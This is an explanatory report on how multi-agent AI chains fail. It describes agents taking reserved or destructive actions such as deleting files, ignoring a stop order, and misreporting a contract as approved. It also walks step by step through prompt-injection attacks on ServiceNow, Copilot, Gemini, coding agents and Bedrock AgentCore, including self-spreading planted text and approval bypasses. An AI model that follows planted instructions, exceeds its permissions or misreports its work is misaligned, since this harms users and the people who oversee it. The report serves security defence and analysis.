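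The second setting removed the advantage of repeated contact. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and lost their context afterwards, so the text survived only if the new agent saved it to a file. The tasks in the planted instructions here included creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files and running an installation script from an unknown source.

The text spread much more often when an agent had saved it in its "soul" file. This file is modelled on OpenClaw's, and the software adds its contents to the agent's standing instructions. Agents with the text in this file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, mainly because they usually did not try to pass it on.

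A planted instruction can still spread quickly at rates like these. If each meeting transmits the text with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p new agents. With a 55% chance of transmission, the threshold is about two new agents.

The message often changed as it passed between agents. A text about AI rights gradually stopped mentioning rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds, each choosing to treat the next one as real. Another text, which promoted American dominance, became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a type of processor, and both texts kept spreading. The texts that stayed intact usually included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

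Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the planted text completely, even when it was already in the model's own soul file, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model was not always safer. Agents with work to do often got sidetracked and did not pass the text on. In a simulated social network, where the planted post competed with unrelated ones, the same method did not produce a text that spread successfully.

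Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but limited for now. Self-spreading texts take a lot of resources to develop, often fail on other models and offer little advantage when compromising one agent already gives access to the machine the whole team uses. They expect such texts to become more useful to attackers if companies give important permissions to agents that outsiders cannot reach directly. The payment agent in the invoice example is already in that position, but it is only one hand-off from the mailbox, so an attacker can reach it without self-spreading text.

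### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Each additional agent gives an attack another chance to fail. Suppose a bookkeeping agent now sits between the email agent and the payment agent. The following probabilities are invented. The planted request passes from the email agent to the bookkeeping agent with probability 0.6. If it gets there, it passes to the payment agent with probability 0.5. If it gets that far, the payment agent sends the money with probability 0.4. The chance that one email succeeds is

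0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

A single email therefore fails 88% of the time. But another email costs the attacker almost nothing, and if 20 emails are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attacker who sends six emails has a better than even chance that at least one will get through the chain. To keep the risk from 20 emails to 10%, the chain could let through only about one in 190.

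The first calculation uses the chance of passing each stage given that the request passed the previous stage. Multiplying rates measured separately can give the wrong answer, especially if the agents run on the same model and the same wording can mislead them all. If every email that fooled the payment agent also fooled the other two, the chance of success would be 0.4, more than three times as high.

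The 92% figure also assumes that each email's result is independent of the others. Suppose the attack always works on 12% of users' systems and never works on the other 88%. It then succeeds against 12% of users whether each receives one email or 20. Similarly, resending identical text to an agent with little randomness in its output tends to produce the same result. Wang set randomness to zero, so eight successes in eight runs of the same test are weaker evidence than eight independent successes.

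The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks on the same target are far from independent. Their attack services succeeded in 134 of 552 runs, or about 24%, across 46 scenarios with twelve runs each. If every run had the same independent chance of success, only one or two scenarios would have withstood all twelve attacks. Instead, 28 did, and in another seven the attack succeeded every time. Success depended heavily on the target, so an attacker may gain more from trying many systems than from repeatedly emailing one.

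An agent's own checks can also make repeated emails fail for the same reason. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes an email agent that compared values in a message with five other sources. Those sources agreed with each other but not with the message, so the agent flagged it as probable fraud. Another message with the same false values would have failed the same check. The agent also rejected unknown senders however they framed their requests, so sending more emails would not have helped a stranger.

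Dependence can also help the attacker. The researchers' fifth version of the attack succeeded after they planted a false bank number in several places, including meeting notes and a list of payees, so that the number appeared correct when the agent compared them. In the invoice example, an email that fails to trigger a payment might still leave the false account number in the email agent's stored notes. If the agent later checked another invoice against those notes, the second email would be more likely to succeed than the first.

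## What have attacks on real products shown?

Since 2025, security researchers have planted instructions in assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and ServiceNow, mostly on their own accounts and test systems. In February 2026, however, an unknown attacker put an unwanted program on the computers of people who had installed a popular coding tool. Only some of these attacks needed a second agent.

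### How a ServiceNow agent recruited a stronger one

The Now Assist case is a second-order prompt injection in a commercial product. Aaron Costello found it in 2025 while leading research at the security company AppOmni, and The Hacker News covered it that November.

The attack relied on default settings that let Now Assist agents pass work to teammates. ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel, and made each agent discoverable when the customer published it. The model also had to support discovery, and both available models did. Two background components matched tasks to agents, and AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

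For the test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets and summarised them. The other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. Costello also set up an ordinary account that could file tickets but not open other people's. The attack then ran in this order:

1. From the ordinary account, Costello filed a ticket with planted instructions in its description. They directed any agent reading the ticket to copy in the contents of a second ticket, which the account could not open, and to look for help from other agents if necessary.
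2. The administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The first agent took the planted text as part of its task. It had no tool for changing records, so ServiceNow's software found it a teammate that did.
4. The second agent copied the private ticket's contents into Costello's ticket.
5. Costello opened the ticket from the ordinary account and read them.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The administrator's permissions therefore applied throughout, and the ordinary account's limits did not. The second agent added the tools for changing records, but the access to the private ticket came from the administrator. If an employee with few privileges had started the same job, the copy should have failed.

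ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on during the tests. With more complex planted text, Costello also got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, on a system that could send mail, to email records to an outsider. AppOmni doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took, so we can't tell how reliably they worked.

ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. ServiceNow's position has some merit, because customers want agents that can hand over work they can't finish, and each component did what its settings allowed. But a customer who didn't know that the agents shared a team had not really chosen to connect them, and the new documentation helps only the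 administrators who read it.

The attack needed both the default settings and tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni advises customers to run any tool that changes records or sends email in supervised mode, so that someone reviews each action. It also advises them to leave one override off, as it is by default. With the override on, an agent that has one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. AppOmni also recommends giving each team only the agents that one task requires, so that an agent reading tickets from strangers can't reach one that edits records. Its last recommendation is continuous monitoring, which it sells, but the other steps require no purchase.

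### When the attacker answers the approval request

Costello next found a flaw in ServiceNow that showed a weakness in supervised mode. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher and reported it on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later, and it became widely known in January 2026.

ServiceNow lets outside services such as Slack pass messages to its chatbot. A version of Now Assist added similar connections to let outside AI agents work with ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni found that these connections used the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone with the secret could send a message with an employee's email address, and the software would treat it as coming from that employee, without asking for a password or a second form of identification.

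This did limited damage by itself, because the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. But Costello also found an internal workflow that could start any active AI agent the impersonated employee had permission to use, even one the customer had never deployed to a channel. ServiceNow had supplied every customer with the same record-management agent, which could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.

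The agent's tool was in supervised mode, so it stopped to ask for confirmation. Costello couldn't see the question but guessed when it would come, and sent a go-ahead eight to ten seconds later. A second go-ahead approved the new role. Costello then used the normal password reset and logged in with full control of the system.

The approval step failed because the software accepted the answer from the same unverified sender that made the request. If the software had sent the question to the administrator's own logged-in session, a person would have had a chance to stop the attack. The invoice example would have the same weakness if the payment agent sent its approval request to the email agent and accepted the reply as the user's.

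In BodySnatcher, Costello gave the agent direct orders under a false name rather than planting text. The attack didn't require misleading a second agent, but the faulty connections existed only because ServiceNow wanted outside agents to reach its own. ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the record-management agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company updated most of the systems it hosts, sent patches to customers who run their own, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni, which profits from such claims, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The flaw was very serious because it let an outsider with a shared secret and an email address become an administrator.

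### Stealing data through one email assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. The company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak those emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack step by step.

The attacker's email read like an ordinary request to a colleague, so it got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect planted instructions. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about something else and Copilot's search brought up the email along with internal files. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

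Two other defences failed to prevent this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The app also blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the attacker could route the data through it. The email included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

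Copilot leaked data even though it could not send emails on its own, so removing an agent's "send email" tool does not necessarily stop it from leaking what it reads. The attack needed only one model. The email supplied the instructions, Copilot had access to the private files, and ordinary software delivered the data.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, but it was real-world only in that it worked on a product in use. Microsoft knew of no customer who had suffered from it.

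A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained what it found. The visit came from the service's computers, not the user's, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. Again, one agent both read the stranger's email and sent the data out.

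### A calendar invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants use an orchestrator that talks to the user and calls separate agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and the phone's own functions. To prevent one agent from triggering another, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start agents, kept each agent's context private and had each agent return only its output.

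That output was enough for an attack, which proceeded as follows:

1. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with planted instructions in the title. If the user's settings allowed invitations from anyone, the event appeared in the calendar without the user accepting it.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The Calendar Agent read the calendar and returned the titles to the orchestrator, including the planted one.
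4. The user thanked Gemini. The planted text had told the orchestrator to wait for a word like this, and it now called the Home Agent.
5. The Home Agent opened the windows in the user's home. In other versions it turned on the boiler or the lights.

The attack got around Google's rule by putting a delay between reading the title and acting on it. The orchestrator, not the Calendar Agent, started the Home Agent, and it did so in a later turn. The Calendar Agent could not control windows, so in this design the attack needed the Home Agent as well.

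Nassi and colleagues may have made the Home Agent sound more independent than it was. Some of the planted titles named the exact function that would pass a phrase to Google Home, which would also work if the Home Agent were just a tool. In that case, Gemini would be closer to one agent with many tools.

The same method could delete calendar events, and on an Android phone it could start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user or open a web page that revealed their rough location. It also sent the titles of six meetings to a website the researchers controlled. The paper counts 14 scenarios, including one from somebody else's earlier demonstration, and describes a self-spreading version only as something attackers could build. Using their own scoring system, Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse and predicted that a combination of defences would lower every risk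 to medium or below.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. In its statement, Google thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the videos they had sent of the attacks working.

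Kumar's *PromptSpy*, a demonstration from Forcepoint, is much weaker evidence, although it sounds closer to the invoice example. It describes a simulation in which a series of agents invents a sender, profiles the recipient, chooses a pretext and writes an email. An AI assistant then summarises the email, and a conversation agent drafts replies. Some of the emails contain hidden text that only the assistant reads, and the simulation compares what happens with and without protection. Kumar writes that the aim is "not to demonstrate executable prompt injection". The simulation attacks no commercial product, and Kumar reports no success rates. Forcepoint's page also promotes the security products it sells. *PromptSpy* helps show where hidden text might enter a chain of email agents, but not whether an attack on a real one would work.

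### One coding agent changes another's settings

Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one check the other's work. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red, how an attacker could use one agent to take control of the other.

Coding agents keep many of their settings in files in the project folder. Rehberger found that planted text could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings so that it no longer asked for approval. Willison (2025) explains that some makers responded by stopping agents from changing their own settings, but this protection failed when a second agent was working on the same machine, because Copilot could still write to the files that controlled Anthropic's Claude Code.

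In Rehberger's example, Copilot reads planted text and adds a malicious server to Claude Code's list of tool connections. It can also add instructions to the file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. When the developer opens Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

The two agents are linked by a file and never exchange messages, and the second may act hours or days after the first. A developer who noticed strange behaviour in Claude Code would have little reason to look for the cause in Copilot.

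Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft decided it was not severe enough to need an immediate fix, but might consider improving its protections. The attack works only if a developer uses both agents on the same files, so it threatens fewer people than a flaw in Copilot alone would. If it succeeds, the attacker's program runs on the developer's computer. Rehberger recommends that agents ask before writing to any hidden configuration file, which would protect the settings of other companies' agents as well as their own.

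Half a year later, Kaplan (2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked, even as agents got better at protecting themselves. Kaplan had reached the same result as Rehberger before learning of Rehberger's work. When a maker protects only its own agent's files, the other agents on the machine depend on someone else to protect theirs.

### Three makers' agents on GitHub

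In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

All three can run as automated jobs on GitHub, where they read bug reports or proposed code changes. On a public project, a stranger can submit either. According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, the attacker puts instructions in text such as the title of a proposed change. The agent reads the text, runs a command that collects passwords or access tokens from the job, and posts them back to GitHub, where the attacker retrieves them.

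This return route makes the attack hard to block. A firewall can stop an agent from contacting an unknown server, but the agent needs to write to GitHub to do its job.

Anthropic's tool inserted the title of the proposed change directly into the model's instructions and didn't limit which tools the model could use. The researchers got the Gemini agent to publish its own access key by adding a section of text falsely marked as trusted. GitHub had given Copilot three extra layers of protection, which filtered the job's stored values, scanned for secrets and restricted network access, but Guan reported bypassing them. Google paid Guan's group $1,337 for the Gemini finding, according to a press report.

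The attack worked on products from three makers, and each version needed only one agent. All three products were vulnerable because that agent read strangers' text where it could also reach valuable credentials.

### The attack that began with Cline's issue sorter

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a bot that used Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes how the bot gave strangers a route to Cline's software releases.

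Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by filing a report. The report's title went straight into the bot's instructions, and the bot could run commands. Khan tested a title that made the bot install a software package, which ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. This worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's project.

The bot had little worth stealing. The only secret directly within its reach was the key that paid for its use of Claude. The route from there to Cline's releases ran through ordinary software:

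1. The attacker's code fills the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs share to save time, until GitHub discards the genuine contents.
2. It puts altered files in their place.
3. A separate job that publishes a test version of Cline each night loads the altered files and runs them.
4. The attacker takes the tokens that this job uses to publish software. The same tokens can publish Cline's main releases.

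None of these steps involves a language model. The nightly job loaded files that showed no sign of being unsafe, so the attack did not require a false claim or a misread instruction.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but got no useful reply. When Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the bot the same day and said it had replaced its tokens. However, it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. Cline later admitted that its delay had been unacceptable.

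On 17 February somebody used the still-active token to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. Automated systems account for some downloads of most developer tools, so the number of people affected was probably smaller than the headline suggests.

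This attack had real victims, but it was mild. The attacker left Cline's own program unchanged, and OpenClaw is a legitimate product, although it is risky to have on a computer without knowing it. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

The evidence that the attack began with the bot is good but indirect. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan noticed failures in the nightly job that matched the traces left by Khan's published tool for testing such attacks. Khan called the bot the most obvious way in but was not certain. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced it, then used the bot to steal the credentials.

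The investigation's title refers to three agents, meaning the bot, Cline and OpenClaw. They did not form a chain in the sense used here. Only the bot had to follow a planted instruction for the attack to work. The attacker altered Cline's installer to deliver OpenClaw, and neither of those two agents gave the other a task.

### Attacks since July 2026

On 8 October the security company Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon platform where companies run their own agents. An attacker only had to chat with one public agent. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of The Decoder's report, the researchers got the agent to use its web tool to access an internal address where the platform keeps temporary credentials. The agent then revealed the credentials in the chat.

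The attacker could use them from outside, without going through the first agent again. By default, AgentCore's permissions let an agent read, change and delete the other agents in the same account and region. That gave the attacker access to those agents' code, private conversations and stored keys. The attacker could also send them tasks, or alter their long-term memory so that they kept misbehaving.

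In this case, having many agents increased the damage but didn't make the break-in easier. The attacker had to mislead only one agent and could do the rest with stolen credentials. A company that gave each agent separate, narrow permissions would have lost much less, even if the first agent had been just as easy to mislead.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Amazon does not regard this as a vulnerability. Even so, the first step has been harder since February, and Zenity found that Amazon had narrowed the default permissions between June and the end of September. Amazon already had a warning about them in April, when Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter kit gave agents overly broad permissions, which it called "Agent God Mode". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* quotes Amazon's reply that companies should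 never use these automatically created permissions in a live system. Like ServiceNow, Amazon attributed the risk to how customers configure the product, although Amazon had supplied the risky configuration.

Earlier, in July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that a single phishing link could have caused the builder, which teams use to make workspace agents in ChatGPT, to create a malicious one. Such an attack could outlast the conversation in which it started, because the new agent would stay in the workspace with whatever access it had received.

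Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that had broken AI agents within a ten-day period that month. Their targets included an agent's stored memory and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

Attackers outside research labs are also trying indirect prompt injection. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for planting instructions. Neither report is evidence of how often the method succeeds. The hidden payment text is aimed at an agent that can both browse and pay, so it would work without a second agent.

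### Which attacks needed more than one agent?

The table marks an attack as needing more than one agent if the version that researchers or attackers used required a second agent to act on text or settings from the first. It leaves out PromptSpy, which did not attack a product, and the July and August reports, which mostly describe attempts or brief findings.

| Case | Demonstration or real attack | More than one agent needed? |
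|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Demonstration | Yes, because the ticket reader could not change records |
| ServiceNow BodySnatcher | Demonstration | No, the attacker gave orders to the record-management agent directly |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration | No |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Demonstration | No |
| Gemini calendar invitation, home devices | Demonstration | Yes, if the Home Agent is a separate agent, as the researchers describe it |
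| Copilot changing Claude Code's settings | Demonstration | Yes |
| Comment and Control, three coding agents | Demonstration | No, each product was vulnerable alone |
| Cline's issue sorter | Real attack | No, ordinary software carried the attack onward |
| AgentCorruption, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Demonstration | No, but the other agents made the damage greater |

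## Can a chain do harm when nobody attacks it?

Agents can pay the wrong bill or delete the wrong files even when nobody attacks them. In its safety notes for Dots, OpenAI warns that a dot could change the wrong file or share private information if it misunderstands a request (quoted in Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*). A chain adds hand-offs between agents, and each one can lose part of what the user asked for.

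### Four ordinary failures

Suppose the user tells the email agent to pay this month's household bills but to ask before paying anything over $300. The email agent asks the payment agent to pay the heating engineer's $480 bill and two smaller ones. The request has the correct payees and amounts but leaves out the limit, so the payment agent pays all three without asking.

A summary can also keep the facts but leave out the rules about using them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Facts Without Rules* (2026) as reporting this pattern. For example, a calendar agent might tell another assistant that its owner has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, but not that the owner wanted this kept private.

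Sometimes the rule stays in the text, but agents no longer treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs security approval before it is sent. The first agent notices that the approval is missing, but the hand-off note describes it as a formality to complete later, and the next agent tries to send the document.

In every run of the main experiment, the first agent correctly identified the missing condition. When the note passed the condition on directly, the final agent never took the forbidden action. When a model compressed the note over several steps, the condition lost its force in 97.2% of runs, and the final agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. With notes that left the problem for somebody else to resolve, the condition lost its force less often (76.7%), but the final agent took the forbidden action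 more often (60.8%). The final agent worked under a rule that mere caveats should not stop it, so a more cautious agent would probably have done better. But that rule does not explain why the notes had weakened the condition.

A guess can be passed on as fact in much the same way. A supplier proposes a meeting "next Friday", meaning the 18th. The email agent guesses that this means the 11th and gives the calendar agent that date. The calendar agent, which can't tell that the date was a guess, moves another appointment to make room. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar error in a series of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

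Two agents can also each rely on the other for a check that neither makes. In the online shop's bug fix, the main agent might mention only the basket code when it asks a subagent to test the change. The subagent tests the basket and leaves the checkout page to the main agent. The main agent reads that all the tests passed and assumes they covered the checkout page.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of checking in more than 2,500 recorded runs. The agents represented different people or companies and ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case in which one went back to a source to test another's factual claim. One agent said it had no web access, although it could have used another route, and its teammates accepted this.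 Another reported that a contract was "Approved and filed" when the lead agent could find no record of approval. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, but the pattern held across every model and type of task they studied.

An agent that checks the work also needs the power to stop it. In one software-release scenario, a security agent flagged a malicious package, but the release agent shipped the code anyway.

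A cancellation can fail if it doesn't reach every agent working on the task. Suppose the user asks the email agent at 9:00 to pay the engineer, and the payment agent schedules the transfer for noon. At 9:05 the user cancels. The email agent stops its own work and confirms the cancellation, but unless something passes the cancellation on to the payment agent, the payment still goes out at noon. A subagent can similarly keep an outdated copy of its parent's memory. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded related failures in which some agents acted on lapsed approvals and some lead agents submitted their final work while still waiting for answers from others.

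### The arithmetic of ten hand-offs

Small losses add up. Suppose each hand-off keeps all the user's conditions 98% of the time, and no later agent restores a condition once it is gone. The 98% is invented. The chance that every condition survives ten hand-offs is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one task in five would reach the last agent with something missing. For comparison, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested an orchestrator that built software through subagents. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but failed to pass it on in time. In one build, the missing detail was the name of the field that held an uploaded contract, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

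Now suppose a check after each hand-off catches and repairs a share d of the losses. The chance that all the conditions survive becomes

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − d))¹⁰

Chen and colleagues provide two possible values for d. In their system, the first agent rewrites each requirement in the user's request as a rule that ordinary code can test. On the same runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model acting as the checker caught 59.0%. These values raise the chance of keeping every condition through ten hand-offs from 82% to about 96% with the code and 92% with the model. This is only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues measured the rates on final decisions and included runs with deliberate tampering.

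The code missed harmful decisions because its rules were faulty. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, it let none through. This kind of check therefore depends on how accurately the first agent reads the request.

A single check at the end can do as well as ten along the way. Without checks, about 18.3% of tasks lose a condition. If one final check catches 78.7% of those, about 3.9% of all tasks get through with a condition missing, which again leaves 96% intact. But the check has to compare the payment with the user's original request. Comparing it with the email agent's message wouldn't reveal the missing $300 limit, because the limit isn't in that message.

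Fewer checks also produce fewer false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly stopped 1% of correct hand-offs, nearly 10% of faultless tasks would be stopped. A check that detects a loss without repairing it prevents the wrong payment but leaves the bill unpaid.

These sums assume that every hand-off is equally risky and every loss is independent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions to estimate how errors grow among agents working in parallel. Experiments on real teams suggest these assumptions are too simple.

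### Two studies from 2025

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the best-known classification of these failures. The final version covers 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 types under three headings:

- System design accounts for about 44% of failures. An agent might ignore its assigned role or not know when to stop.
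- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%. One agent might withhold information that another needs, or ignore what another has told it.
- Poor verification accounts for about 24%. An agent might check the result badly or not at all.

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often a chain fails. Adding a verification step raised task success by 15.6% in one test, but many of the failures began earlier, in the system's design. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and the shares could be quite different with current ones. The categories have lasted better, as lost conditions and missing checks both appear in the 2026 studies.

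Later that year, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents under equal computing budgets. The researchers, mostly at Google, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research and coding.

| Arrangement | Average success | Error growth in the run records |
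|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents whose answers are simply joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| An orchestrator, with some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| An orchestrator only | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed more than half the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that using a team multiplied the number of failed tasks by only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table imply a factor of about 1.2 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams.

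Whether several agents helped depended mainly on the task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or looked at operations. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One team used separate agents to look up a recipe, check the materials and make the object, although a single agent could do all this in three short turns.

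Across all the tasks, using a team made almost no difference on average. The most reliable pattern was that extra agents tended to hurt results when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models tested were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models pass that threshold on many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, fewer jobs now benefit from a team. But the threshold was measured on older models and could be different for current ones.

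### Supervisors finish more work and break more limits

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents did things the user had told them not to do, which neither of the previous two studies focused on. It used newer models and 600 office tasks, with no attacker involved. Each task combined work the user wanted with actions the user had reserved for later approval, and the agents had the tools for both. In one finance task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved.

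Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, a network of equal agents in 0.7%, and agents under a hierarchy of supervisors in 11.7%. The hierarchies also completed the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the networks, so a company that measured only completion would choose the riskier design.

The agents took reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three. This increase doesn't follow the pattern of the ten-hand-off calculation, because more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first hand-off, even in the deepest hierarchies, and adding levels did not consistently increase the losses. Deeper teams were more likely to act on a loss once it had happened. They also made more hand-offs and had more opportunities to use their tools, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

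These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that an orchestrator was best at containing errors, because an orchestrator can notice a conflict between two subagents' answers more easily than a limit missing from its own instructions to them. An orchestrator can therefore improve the work while weakening the user's control over it.

Mixing models made this worse. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the user's limit, but their hierarchies took a reserved action in only about 1% of tasks because the agents at the end of the chain acted with restraint. When Sol led the hierarchy and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, the rate rose to 24.9%, compared with an average of about 9% for hierarchies made up entirely of Nano. Testing the lead model alone would not reveal this risk.

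Checking each action against the user's original request reduced reserved actions in every combination of models, and lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This supports putting a check just before the action and giving it the user's own words. But the tasks were artificial and did not include coding, where people have reported some of the worst accidents.

### Accidents reported in 2026

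In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that OpenAI's Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. Xu and colleagues write that Shumer had asked Codex to clean up one project folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a review subagent misinterpreted the shorthand for the home directory and ran a command that deleted the directory's contents.

The developer Joey Kudish described a similar accident, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The agent finished the job correctly, then began a clean-up that Kudish had not requested. Kudish said it gave a subagent a wrong or incomplete path, and the subagent started deleting files from the home directory. Backups saved the files. Of the reported cases, this is the clearest example of a harmful hand-off, because the error was in what one agent passed to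 another.

Delegation plays a smaller role in OpenAI's explanation. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as saying the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redirect the home-directory setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A single agent could make the same error, but subagents in a chain normally inherit that full access, so a mistake by any of them can affect all the user's files.

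Two other accidents reported that year do not appear to have depended on delegation, since neither account mentions a subagent. Bruno Lemos, another developer, said that GPT-5.6 Sol had cleared the tables of a live database by running destructive tests. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a similar allegation about Claude Code.

The best-known case from February involved a single agent. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it compressed a large inbox to fit the model's context. The agent began deleting emails and didn't stop when Yue ordered it to from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

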